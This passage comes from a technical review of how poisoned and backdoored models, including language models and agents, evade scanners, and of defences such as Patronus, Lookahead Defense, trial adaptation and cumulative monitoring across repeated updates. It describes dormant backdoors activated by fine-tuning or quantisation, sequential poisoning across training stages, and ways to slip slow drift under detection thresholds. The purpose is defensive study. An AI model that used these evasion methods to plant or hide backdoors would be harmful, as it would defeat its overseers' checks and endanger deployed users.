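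They compared the two sets with the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. Across models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, which corresponds to three to six shared heads out of ten. Randomly chosen sets would have an index below 0.01. The triggers thus seem to work largely through heads that the models already use to choose a language.

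If harmful backdoors from pre-training work in the same way, a detector that looks for unusual internal activity may find little, because activity after a trigger would resemble activity on normal French or German text. Lasnier and colleagues suggest monitoring the heads responsible for a known behaviour instead. Disabling those heads would be risky, since ordinary behaviour depends on them too. The effect was also inconsistent, as disabling the shared heads made German text harder for the models to predict but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute the French result to the large amount of French in the training data.

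The study does not show that pre-training causes the overlap, because it did not include a model that had learned the same triggers through fine-tuning, and these models could already switch languages. Hughes and colleagues found that the internal directions linked to their fine-tuned backdoors differed from those for the same bad behaviour without a trigger. That would fit a real difference between pre-training and fine-tuning, but they used other models, behaviours and measurements. The two kinds of training look alike in how early the models detect the trigger. The GAPERON models do so within the first 7.5% to 25% of their layers, and Reese and colleagues' probes on fine-tuned models reached nearly their full accuracy after about four of 32 layers, or 12.5%.

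## Experiments on components that turn harmful only after adaptation

A scanner examines a downloaded component before the provider adapts it. In most of the test models described so far, the backdoor already worked at that point, but dormant poisoning has no visible effect until someone adapts the component. In the earlier notation for comparing weights, the insurer scans $W_0+B$ but deploys $W_0+B+F$, where $F$ is its own fine-tuning, so a clean scan of the first may be weak evidence that the second is clean.

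*Watch your steps* (2025) first demonstrated this kind of poisoning in language models. Its poisoned models performed well and seemed harmless at release. After users fine-tuned them on harmless data, the models inserted advertisements, complied with harmful requests or refused ordinary ones, depending on the version. This happened across several datasets, training lengths and fine-tuning methods. Fine-tuning itself triggered the behaviour, so a search for trigger phrases would have had nothing to find before or after adaptation.

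### Six defences on the BadBone models

*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied image classifiers whose backdoor works only if a user has adapted the model by prompt learning and the picture contains the trigger, a small patch. Prompt learning leaves the weights unchanged. It learns a border of pixels to add to every image, so that a model trained on one set of classes can sort pictures into another. Before adaptation, one poisoned model put 0.10% of pictures with the trigger in the attacker's class, the same as a clean model. After adaptation to CIFAR-10, attack success rates were close to 99%.

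Yang and colleagues tried six published defences. They ran the first four in the table on six models with three different architectures, and the last two on one model.

| Defence | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Detection | Passed all six models |
| ABS | Detection | Passed all six models |
| MNTD | Detection | Flagged both models of one architecture, but mostly missed the other four |
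| NAD | Removal | Left most of the backdoor's effect, with 99% attack success before and after in one model |
| CLP | Removal | Removed the backdoor, but accuracy fell from 78% to 52% |
| D-BR | Removal | Left the backdoor in place, and accuracy fell to 14% |

Yang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD on the adapted models, with the learned border in place, and the scans missed the backdoor. By then the backdoor needed only its trigger, so dormancy before adaptation cannot be the whole explanation. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* nevertheless attributes the clean scans to their timing, since a scan before adaptation finds only ordinary behaviour. Yang and colleagues themselves attribute the misses to the two conditions, which is hard to reconcile with their set-up.

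A simpler explanation for three of the six models is that their trigger moved each picture to the next class in the list instead of to one fixed class, so Neural Cleanse had no single target class to find. It is less clear why it missed the other three. Scanning again with these tools after adaptation would not have helped, so the result is worse for a provider than Help Net Security's account suggests.

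MNTD's partial success is also uncertain. At least 98% of its 50 classifiers flagged the two models built on BiT-M-RN50, a large image network. The reported scores cover only backdoored models, so they do not show whether the classifiers would also flag a clean BiT-M-RN50.

Comparing the poisoned model with a clean one might have revealed a clue that the scanners missed. After adaptation to CIFAR-10, a clean ResNet50 classified 52% of ordinary pictures correctly and the poisoned one 91%, while the poisoned one had lost about four percentage points of accuracy on its original task. The higher CIFAR-10 accuracy shows that someone had already trained the model on similar pictures, but this could be innocent, and a user would probably welcome the result. The clue also disappeared when Yang and colleagues poisoned a smaller model using a different photo collection. Accuracy was then 54% with or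 without the backdoor, and the attack still worked 98% of the time.

BadBone concerns image classifiers and works best if the user follows the supplier's advice on matching old classes to new ones. Help Net Security reports no known case in a deployed system.

### Patronus

Scanning before adaptation can work if the poisoning leaves a trace that does not depend on the later task. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) looks for such traces in models like BERT, which turn a text into a vector. A user normally adds a classifier that turns the vector into a label, such as "spam", so before adaptation there are no wrong labels to detect. In the attacks it covers, adding a trigger word to almost any text produces the same vector, so a classifier added later will tend to give every triggered text the same label.

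In a clean BERT, adding a word to a text barely changed its vector, which had a cosine similarity of 0.97 to the original. In a backdoored BERT, adding a trigger reduced this similarity to 0.08, and the vectors of different texts with the same trigger had a similarity of 0.99 to one another.

Patronus searches for words that have this effect:

1. Choose eight candidate triggers at random and insert them into ordinary texts.
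2. Compute the vector of every text, with and without a candidate.
3. Use the model's gradients to replace the candidates with words that should lower the loss below, and repeat.
4. Confirm a candidate if triggered texts have a similarity below 0.4 to their originals and above 0.9 to one another.
5. Remove confirmed triggers from the vocabulary and search again for others.

The loss is

$$\mathcal L=\sum_i\frac{-1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_a/\tau)},$$

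where $z_i$ is the vector of text $i$, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is a constant. $P(i)$ contains the other texts with the same candidate, or the other unaltered texts if $i$ has none. The loss is low when texts with the same candidate have similar vectors and texts with different candidates do not. Ordinary words rarely produce this pattern.

Trigger words stay the same through fine-tuning, so if the insurer finds them before adaptation, it could still block them afterwards or train the adapted model to ignore them. A record of what poisoned vectors looked like before adaptation may be useless by then, because fine-tuning changes the vectors.

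Zhao and colleagues tested Patronus on 436 backdoored models from eight families, including BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. It found at least one trigger in 435 of them. The paper's headline figure of 98.3% is the average for the family that includes the one model where it found none. In a separate test on 180 models with six triggers each, Patronus found nearly all single-token triggers, but only 77% to 86% of triggers that were whole words split into several tokens. An earlier method, LMSanitator, found 61% to 76% of these multi-token words and usually took longer.

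Patronus flagged none of 15 clean models, so its false positive rate could still be as high as 18% (one-sided 95% bound). In backdoored models, only about half of the words it flagged were planted triggers. Zhao and colleagues consider the other words side effects of the poisoning and find them useful for repairing the model. However, an input filter that used these words would block ordinary text containing them.

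The repair worked well on BERT. After fine-tuning, one attack controlled the label of every triggered film review. When Zhao and colleagues added the recovered triggers to the fine-tuning data with correct labels, the attack succeeded on 7.7% of triggered reviews, about the same as for a clean model, which also mislabels some reviews.

These results assume that the defender has the weights and some clean text, and that the trigger is a token or a word, which in the whole-word search must come from a list of 7,000. All the main test models came from three closely related attacks that produce the pattern Patronus looks for. The only larger model was GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion weights, and it was tested on classification. Zhao and colleagues argue that a writing style used as a trigger would be easy to spot, but their example is text rewritten in the style of the Bible. Patronus would also have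 no trigger to find in the *Watch your steps* models.

### Lookahead Defense

A provider can also try to prevent fine-tuning from activating the poison. Lee, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents*, start from the attacker's need to make the released model look safe. Its safe behaviour gives the provider a standard for checking later changes, without a trusted reference model. Their method, Lookahead Defense, works as follows:

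1. **Record safe behaviour.** Give the released model harmful requests $x_i$ from public safety tests and save its responses $y_i$, such as refusals. Fifty examples were enough in the experiments.
2. **Write harmless versions.** Have the same model rewrite each request as a harmless one, $\tilde x_i$, on the same subject. A request to install software from an untrusted link might become a request to open the official download page. Keep the pair only if the model responds differently to the two.
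3. **Preview the update.** Before each fine-tuning step, make a temporary copy of the model and move its weights in the direction that the task data suggests:
$$\theta'_t=\theta_t-\eta_t\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla L_{\text{task}}(\theta_t)\big),$$
where $\theta_t$ are the current weights and $\eta_t$ is the step size.
4. **Measure the change.** Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the cross-entropy of the saved response to the harmful request, which is high when the model is unlikely to give it, and $\tilde\ell_i(\theta)$ the same for the harmless version. Compare the preview with the released model $\theta_0$:
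$$\delta_i=\ell_i(\theta'_t)-\ell_i(\theta_0),\qquad \tilde\delta_i=\tilde\ell_i(\theta_0)-\tilde\ell_i(\theta'_t).$$
5. **Penalise harmful changes.** Train on
$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\frac{\mu}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\max(0,\delta_i)+\max(0,\tilde\delta_i)\big],$$
where $n$ is the number of examples and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the cross-entropy of a refusal to a harmful request was 0.2 at release and is 0.5 in the preview. The refusal has become less likely, so this example adds 0.3 to the sum. If the cross-entropy of the same refusal to the harmless version rises from 4.0 to 4.5, it adds nothing, because the model should not refuse that request. A fall from 4.0 to 3.6 would add 0.4. Updates that make neither response worse add no penalty.

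The table shows the percentage of responses or actions that were harmful. For agents, each figure is the average of two tests, one of which covers tools or risks not part of the poisoning.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with Lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, chat | 3.0 | 92.5 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, chat | 0.0 | 61.5 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B, chat | 0.0 | 82.5 | 2.0 |
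| Qwen3-4B, agent that calls tools | 14.0 | 93.9 | 3.5 |
| Granite-4.2-8B, agent that calls tools | 13.2 | 90.2 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, agent that reads screens | 23.3 | 80.3 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, agent that reads screens | 8.3 | 64.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, chat, never poisoned | 0.5 | 9.5 | 0.0 |

Lookahead had little effect on how well the models learned their new tasks. Some competing defences suppressed the harmful behaviour just as well but made the chat models refuse ordinary requests far more often, up to 56% of the time compared with 7.6% for Lookahead. Each training step with Lookahead took at most 17% longer than with those defences.

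In one longer run, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned Qwen3-4B chat model for 3,000 steps on school mathematics problems. Without a defence, the model complied with 72.0% of harmful requests. With Lookahead, it complied with none and refused 5.2% of harmless requests. Their standard tests contain 200 harmful and 250 harmless requests. Lookahead also worked when they fine-tuned the model on three tasks in a row.

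Lookahead preserves the released model's behaviour, including its faults. In one of the two Granite tests, the agent took harmful actions 26% of the time both before and after fine-tuning with Lookahead. The saved responses can also be wrong. When Lee and colleagues replaced a quarter of them with harmful ones, the rate of harmful behaviour rose to 3.5% in a chat model and to 21% in an agent that reads screens.

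The protection also depends on which requests the provider includes. Publicly available safety tests would not cover a claims assistant that starts to favour certain claimants, and Lee and colleagues did not test the advertising behaviour from *Watch your steps*. Their largest models had 8 billion weights, and they did not test poisoning designed to get past Lookahead.

Lookahead suppresses the behaviour without identifying the component as poisoned. It also reduced harmful answers in the clean Qwen3-4B, where ordinary fine-tuning had accidentally weakened refusals. A good result therefore gives no evidence about where the component came from or whether it is safe to use elsewhere. If the insurer's next monthly update omitted the defence, the poison could still become active.

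### Compression as an adaptation

Fine-tuning is not the only change that can activate dormant poisoning. Providers often quantise a model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. With four bits, a weight can take only 16 values. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) describes the change as

$$\delta=Q(W)-W,$$

where $W$ are the original weights and $Q(W)$ the quantised ones. In a poisoned model, this rounding turns harmless behaviour into harmful behaviour. A detector that examines $W$ finds nothing, because the backdoor is not yet active.

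Quantisation is easier to test than fine-tuning because a provider can produce the exact quantised model before release. In every experiment in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026), testing the quantised model would have exposed the planted behaviour. The tests still have to cover that behaviour, and different quantisation methods produce different weights.

*Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) applies the same idea to adapters. The poisoned adapter's weight statistics looked much like those of a harmless one, so inspecting the adapter alone gave little warning. The paper proposes running the adapter with both the original and quantised base models on tasks with known answers, and counting the new errors. The insurer could do this with a few hundred old claims whose correct outcomes it knows.

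Running an ordinary backdoor scanner on the quantised model may not be enough. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) found that Neural Cleanse still worked on a traffic-sign dataset after four-bit quantisation but failed completely on CIFAR-10. *ReQOR* (2026) takes an approach closer to Lookahead's by using the original model's harmless computation as a reference for repairing the quantised one.

### Trial adaptation

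A provider can look for dormant poisoning directly by fine-tuning a copy of the component and testing it before and after. It should not use Lookahead in this trial, because that would suppress the behaviour it is looking for. It also needs to give a clean model the same fine-tuning, since harmless training can weaken refusals too. If $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the suspect model's rates of bad behaviour before and after the trial, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are the clean model's, the useful figure is

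$$(a_1-a_0)-(c_1-c_0).$$

For Lee and colleagues' poisoned and clean versions of Qwen3-4B, this difference is (61.5 − 0.0) − (9.5 − 0.5), or 52.5 percentage points, which is too large to mistake for the ordinary loss of safety during adaptation. A weaker effect would be harder to recognise. If the poisoned model had reached only 15%, it would have given 30 harmful answers out of 200, compared with the clean model's 19, and chance could plausibly produce that gap.

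The insurer could use the laboratory's original as the clean model when testing the outside firm's version. If it suspects the laboratory, it would need a similar model from another source, which might respond differently to the same training for reasons unrelated to poisoning.

The trial should resemble the planned adaptation as closely as possible. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), activation of the planted behaviour drops sharply when the user's task conflicts with it, and it is unclear how far the attack generalises. For example, a trial that taught the model to answer in one word might not reveal planted advertisements that would later appear in letters to customers.

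A provider therefore has reason to test at three points:

| What to test | What the test adds | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The component as downloaded | Can reject a bad component before the provider builds on it | About an hour per model for a thorough Patronus search, and access to the weights |
| A trial adaptation | Can reveal behaviour that fine-tuning activates and link it to the component | Two fine-tuning runs, tests before and after each, and a comparable clean model |
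| The adapted system | Covers the exact weights and precision that customers will use, including poison from the provider's own data | New tests after every change, and further work to find the source of any problem |

A trial on a small model needs only modest computing power. At the speeds Lee and colleagues report for a model with 3 billion weights, 2,000 steps take less than two hours on one workstation graphics card. Testing probably takes more effort, because someone has to decide which behaviours to look for and judge the answers.

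A backdoor like BadBone's could pass all three tests because, even after adaptation, it activates only when the trigger is present. Yang and colleagues suggest checking whether a model behaves consistently across different prompts and tasks, but leave this to future work.

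## Experiments on repeated updates after deployment

The insurer's assistant changes every month, so the insurer would have to repeat its tests for as long as the product lasts. Test coverage can be high at launch and fall later without anyone deciding to lower it.

### The arithmetic of fifty updates

Suppose that a share $\pi$ of updates is poisoned, and that each update goes through a test with detection rate $d$. The chance of missing at least one poisoned update out of $N$ is

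$$1-\big(1-\pi(1-d)\big)^N .$$

If $\pi$ is 1% and $N$ is 50 (a little over four years of monthly updates), the chance is about 5% with a detection rate of 90% and about 26% with a rate of 40%.

False alarms build up too. With a false positive rate of 5% per update, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 clean updates is $1-0.95^{50}$, or 92%. Reducing that chance to 5% requires a rate of about 0.1% per update. The provider can reach that rate by raising the threshold, but will then miss more poisoned updates. If the scores of clean and poisoned updates both follow normal distributions with the same spread, a test that catches 90% of poisoned updates at a 5% false positive rate catches only about 44% at 0.1%. The chance of missing a poisoned update over the whole period rises from 5% to 24%.

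The 1% share is only illustrative. The formula also holds only if updates are independent, but an attacker who gets past a test once can try the same method again. The assumption that the detection rate stays the same for four years is more doubtful.

The detection rate might fall partly because of the cost of testing. A provider that tests its first release for two weeks may run only a short automated check on the thirtieth update, because each monthly change looks minor. It is unclear how common this is. If the insurer's detection rate were 90% for the first ten updates and 40% for the other 40, it would have a 22% chance of missing at least one poisoned update.

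### Old thresholds on a new model

Detection can also get worse even when the provider runs the same test every month. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear probes to recognise harmful prompts from a model's internal activity. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then replaced the model with a later public version without changing the probe or threshold.

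Replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with its chat version raised the probe's false positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%, although its AUROC barely changed, from 91.7% to 91.1%. Moving from the first to the second version of the chat model almost eliminated false positives, but the share of harmful prompts that the probe flagged fell from 74% to 37%, again with almost no change in AUROC. A provider would notice the increase in false alarms in the first case, but could easily mistake the drop in alarms in the second for an improvement.

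AUROC misses these changes because it depends only on whether harmful prompts score higher than benign ones. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the order stays the same but more benign prompts pass the threshold. Let $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ be the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores before the update, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ the values afterwards. If the scores are roughly normal, the false positive rate at threshold $T$ changes by a factor of about

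$$G=\frac{\bar\Phi\big((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{\bar\Phi\big((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)},$$

where $\bar\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. A 1% threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the old mean. If the mean rises by half an old standard deviation and the spread grows by 20%, the threshold is only 1.52 new standard deviations above the new mean, and the false positive rate becomes 6.4%.

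A provider can compute $G$ from stored benign prompts without labelling new data. Shire and Kim tested a check based on $G$ across the layers of the models in their first set of updates. It flagged 92% of the cases in which the false positive rate had changed by at least a factor of two, and passed 90% of the others. A check based on AUROC flagged only 2% of the cases with such a change.

Most updates in that first set turned a base model into a chat model, a much larger change than a month of fine-tuning. The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons. In a second set, which mostly covered updates to models that already followed instructions, it doubled or halved in three of nine. The smallest updates were between later stages of chat training, and they changed the rate by less than a quarter. One monthly update may therefore have little effect on the false positive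 rate at a fixed threshold, though a long series might have more. The probes were used to detect harmful prompts rather than poisoning, but the same reasoning applies to any detector with a fixed threshold on internal activity.

Some poisoning detectors fix their thresholds at the start. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) proposes a defence for models that learn a series of tasks. The defence computes a threshold from the weight changes on one clean task, applies it to every later task, and restores the earlier weights if a task looks poisoned. The rollback is useful, but the first task may be a poor guide to how much the model should change on tasks much later in the series.

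Resetting the threshold on stored benign prompts after each update brought Shire and Kim's false positive rate back to within about 4% of its target in the first set. But this lets an attacker weaken the probe by tampering with the stored prompts. With 1,000 of them, the threshold for a 1% false positive rate is about the tenth-highest score. An attacker who adds ten harmful prompts with very high scores can raise the threshold to those scores, and the probe then flags at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

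### Ageing references, user data and small steps

The reference model used for comparisons also becomes outdated. Last month's version differs little from the new one, so there are few legitimate changes to rule out, but it may already be poisoned. The laboratory's original model is easier to trust, but after 50 updates most of the differences from it will be legitimate, which makes poisoning harder to detect.

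*When the World Lies* (2026) shows that detecting poisoning can depend on having a clean model closely matched to the suspect one. It concerns world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. Three of four poisoned models fell within the normal range of seven clean ones on every routine measure. The poisoned models' predictions drifted slightly more over several steps, but this did not help identify them without a matched clean model, and a version from three years earlier would be a poor match.

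The source of the data also changes after release. A laboratory can choose its first fine-tuning set carefully, but outsiders can influence the conversations and ratings used in the insurer's monthly updates. Boisvert and colleagues studied a related risk in AI agents, whose developers often record a strong "teacher" model using live websites and tools, then train a cheaper model on the recordings. An attacker who controls a page the teacher visits can cause it to produce poisoned examples. This yielded 200 poisoned examples out of 4,000 in one test and 1,242 out of 54,000 in another.

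This attack worked even though the attacker never touched the training files. A provenance check might make the data look safer, because the provider's own teacher recorded every example. Boisvert and colleagues found that the screening tools they tried either failed to stop their attacks or raised too many false alarms to be practical.

Most checks evaluate each update alone. If the insurer rejects any update that raises the rate of biased claims decisions by more than two percentage points, fifty updates that each add half a point would all pass, and together they would add 25 points. An attacker could similarly spread 250 poisoned examples over 50 months, at five a month, though the effect of one month's examples might fade before the next month's arrived.

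### Poison in two training stages

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence against judging training stages separately in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. They studied the stages that turn a base model into an assistant, which resemble the insurer's monthly updates on new conversations and staff ratings. Supervised fine-tuning comes first, then preference training, either directly on compared answers with DPO (direct preference optimization) or through a reward model with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm.

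The models were Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights. The supervised set contained 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. The backdoor made the model comply with such requests when the prompt contained the trigger, an ordinary-sounding sentence. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, gave an attack success rate above 90% before preference training. Clean preference training of either kind then reduced the rate to nearly zero, so even an auditor who knew the trigger would have passed the model at that point.

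The table gives results for the smallest Qwen3 model with DPO.

| Refusal examples poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that attackers who look negligible alone can be dangerous together. This is only partly true for DPO, because poisoned preference pairs already worked well alone. The comparison between budgets is also inexact. The percentages refer to two datasets, so two attacks that each total 1.5% may involve different numbers of examples.

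The conclusion fits PPO better. Poisoning 5% of the comparisons used to train the reward model had almost no effect alone, and the effect of poisoning the supervised data did not persist after clean PPO. Combining the two attacks produced a working backdoor in the three larger models. According to the paper's text, the smallest Qwen3 model resisted the combined attack. However, the paper also labels a grid of successful combined attacks with that model's name, so it is unclear which model those results come from.

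Sanderson and colleagues describe the backdoor as deactivated by clean preference training, not eliminated, which suggests that later poison could reactivate it. Most of their experiments do not test this. In the combined attacks, the backdoor was still active when the poisoned preference training began, so the later poison may only have kept it active. The closest test was a three-stage experiment with clean DPO between the poisoned supervised stage and the poisoned reward model, and the reward model did not reactivate the backdoor. A backdoor planted during DPO was more durable and lasted into PPO.

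The strong results also come from one attacker who used the same trigger in both stages. When two attackers used different triggers, each trigger had its own effect, and the later poison dominated if both appeared in a prompt. In the PPO version, neither trigger had much effect. Two unconnected attackers are therefore less worrying than a single attacker with access to both the insurer's conversations and its ratings. To catch that attacker, the insurer would have to examine the two datasets together and test the model after both stages.

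### Why some backdoors survive later training

Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor disappeared after clean preference training, which seems to conflict with Hubinger and colleagues' finding that safety training did not reliably correct sleeper agents. Other experiments give results between these extremes.

| Experiment | Later training | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Sanderson and colleagues, 0.5% or 2% of refusals poisoned | Clean preference training on harmless answers | Almost nothing |
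| Guo and colleagues, three ordinary backdoors in an image classifier | Two or three new tasks | Nothing that worked |
| Cui and colleagues, ordinary backdoors in language models | Several rounds of clean fine-tuning | 30% to 50% of the original effect |
| Cui and colleagues, a backdoor built to last | The same | Over 99% |
| Boisvert and colleagues, agents trained on 25% or 50% poisoned data | Thousands of clean examples | Attack success above 90% |

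In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) tested models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. In their setup, a user fine-tuned the released model first on clean examples of the task the attacker had targeted, then on unrelated tasks. Clean training on film reviews reduced one ordinary backdoor's attack success rate from 100% to 70%, but had no effect on a backdoor designed to persist. This was because clean training moved the weights in a direction that weakened the ordinary backdoor but supported the persistent one.

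Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, found that how much an update changes the model also affects whether a backdoor survives. Developers often use training methods designed to stop a model from forgetting old skills. In a small image classifier, a method that discourages changes to important weights altered them less than half as much as one that rehearses old examples. The paper's persistent backdoors relied on parts of the network that stay stable. Cui and colleagues likewise found that methods against forgetting can help a backdoor survive. The insurer may therefore preserve planted behaviour if it protects its assistant's existing skills during each update.

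Two other differences probably explain much of the gap between the studies. Sanderson and colleagues' preference data taught the model to give harmless answers, the opposite of what the backdoor did. Clean data about airline bookings or insurance claims contains little that would change how a model responds to a harmful request. Sanderson and colleagues also used about 22 to 90 poisoned examples to create their backdoor, whereas Boisvert and colleagues poisoned a quarter or half of the data for their starting models. In another test by Boisvert and colleagues, reinforcement learning that rewarded completed tasks improved the agents' ordinary work but left the backdoor in place. No study varied all these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is uncertain.

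A provider therefore cannot rely on later updates to remove a backdoor from its model, especially if the attacker planned for those updates. But if the backdoor lasts, the provider has more than one chance to find it. A provider that keeps old model versions and their training data can later run new detectors on those versions.

### False facts under continued pre-training

Poison added after release does not need a trigger. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) studied false facts in continued pre-training, where a provider trains an existing model on new text to keep its knowledge current. They used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. For each question, they wrote a true answer and a plausible false one, such as "cheetah" and "tiger" for the fastest-running animal. They put the answers into many kinds of text, from news reports to forum posts.

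To measure which answer the model preferred, they computed

$$\Delta LL=\log p(y^+\mid x)-\log p(y^-\mid x),$$

where $x$ is the question, $y^+$ the true answer and $y^-$ the false one. If the model gives the true answer a probability of 0.6 and the false one 0.1, the difference is about 1.8. If an update changes these to 0.4 and 0.3, the difference falls to 0.3, although the model still prefers the truth.

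When 10% of the training examples were false, the models gave the planted answer 5% to 9% of the time. When half were false, the rate was 27% to 33%, and when at least 90% were false, it exceeded 55%, peaking at about 64% in the largest model. The paper's summary says that poisoning of 50% to 100% changed over 55% of answers, which overstates the effect of 50% poisoning. The share of unclear answers stayed fairly steady, so the models mostly replaced correct answers with false ones instead of becoming less certain.

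These changes would be easy to miss with general tests. Commonsense reasoning got worse, but scores on tests of alignment, such as a preference for helpful and harmless answers, stayed largely the same. The models tended to keep their original preference through many checkpoints and then switch within a few. When all the examples were false, a visible shift came after only about 100,000 tokens. A quarterly review could therefore find nothing wrong even if the model's answer changed before the next one.

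The experiment exaggerates the danger of a small amount of misinformation because its training text contained only the tested facts. At 10% poison, one in ten statements about those facts was false, not one in ten documents in a large, varied collection. Most of a real update would concern other subjects. An attacker might find it easier to dominate the text on an obscure subject, but Churina and colleagues found that common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones.

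The insurer could keep a private list of questions about the most important facts in its policies and check $\Delta LL$ on them after every update. This would catch a false rule about water damage only if the list covered water damage. The questions should stay out of the training data, since a model that has memorised the list could pass the check and still get related cases wrong.

### Each update or the total change

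Repeated poisoning can also help a defender, because many small changes in the same direction may be easier to detect together than one at a time. Behfar and Mortier (2026) analyse this in *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model on their own data and send back weight changes. Their method trains several copies of the model, each with a different random sample of devices, and compares the copies.

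Let a share $p$ of the devices be malicious, and let each malicious device add the same bias $b$ to its weight changes. If each copy averages $n$ changes and takes a step of size $\eta$, one round of poisoning increases the expected squared distance between two copies by

$$\Delta=\frac{2\eta^2}{n}\Big(p(1-p)\|b\|^2+p\,(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_m-\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_h)\Big).$$

Here $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_m$ and $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_h$ are the total variances of the malicious and honest changes. If the bias persists for $T$ rounds and each round uses an independent sample, the expected increase in the sum of these distances is $T\Delta$. The evidence grows with every round unless the malicious changes vary so much less than the honest ones that $\Delta$ falls to zero.

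The noise also grows, but more slowly. If the rounds are independent, the random variation in the sum grows with $\sqrt T$, so the signal-to-noise ratio improves by a factor of $\sqrt T$, or about seven after 50 rounds.

Comparing parallel copies also misses the shift they have in common, because the poison moves the average of every copy by the same amount, $\eta p b$, which cancels out in the comparison. The copies differ only because some happen to have more malicious devices than others. If all the data were poisoned in the same way, $p(1-p)$ would be zero and the bias would create no difference between the copies. A comparison with a trusted earlier version would still include the common shift.

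Behfar and Mortier simulated 100 devices with a few short hand-written prompts. In their comparison of attack types, the method's AUROC was about 65% to 70% for backdoors but typically 30% to 45% for slow drift, which is worse than guessing. Under the theorem's assumptions, a persistent bias leaves evidence, but the theorem does not guarantee that a practical detector will find it in 20 rounds.

The insurer can test either each update or the total change since a trusted version. Suppose a score varies from month to month by one standard deviation when nothing is wrong. In the table, each approach has a 5% chance of raising at least one false alarm over 50 updates.

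| Poisoning | Chance of detection, testing each update | Chance of detection, testing the total once |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts the score by 0.3 standard deviations every month | 13% | 68% |
| Shifts the score by 3 standard deviations in one month | 47% | 11% |

The total detects slow drift much better because the small shifts add up, but it is worse at detecting a single bad update because 50 months of ordinary variation obscures the effect. These figures assume normal, independent variation and a provider that knows how clean updates behave. The provider has to wait until the end for the result in the last column.

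A cumulative sum test, usually called CUSUM, avoids the wait. *SafeDream* (2026), which uses the test to spot jailbreak attempts that develop over a conversation, gives the formula

$$G_t=\max(0,\;G_{t-1}+\Lambda_t-\kappa),\qquad G_0=0,$$

where $\Lambda_t$ is the new score and $\kappa$ the normal level. The test raises an alarm when $G_t$ reaches a limit $A$. Suppose that the rate of bad answers is normally about 2%, and the insurer sets $\kappa$ at 2.5% to allow for noise and $A$ at 4 percentage points. Monthly rates of 3%, 3%, 4%, 3% and 4% would bring the sum to 0.5, 1, 2.5, 3 and 4.5, so the alarm would sound in the fifth month. A rule that rejected only updates above 5% would have passed all five.

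*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) similarly uses CUSUM to detect a simulated gradual return of bias in a deployed model. An attacker can evade the test by keeping deviations below $\kappa$, so that they never accumulate. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026), a CUSUM screen of fine-tuning data detected aggressive poisoning but lost power when the attacker kept the changes small.

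Checks on weights involve the same choice. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) compares each version of a classifier with the one before it. The method summarises the internal change for each class in a vector $x$ and measures how unusual that vector is compared with earlier clean updates:

$$D_M^2=(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the clean changes. It flags the update if $D_M^2$ is higher than chance would normally produce. This is a sensible test for sudden changes, but it treats the previous version as clean. If one poisoned update passes, the next comparison starts from a poisoned model.

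Comparing the current weights with the original avoids this, but the difference then includes more harmless change. If 50 harmless updates of equal size point in unrelated directions, their combined length is about seven times that of one update. The insurer could compare the current weights with the previous version every month and with the trusted original perhaps twice a year. It should count both tests when it sets its limit on false alarms.

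### Auditing each fine-tuning job

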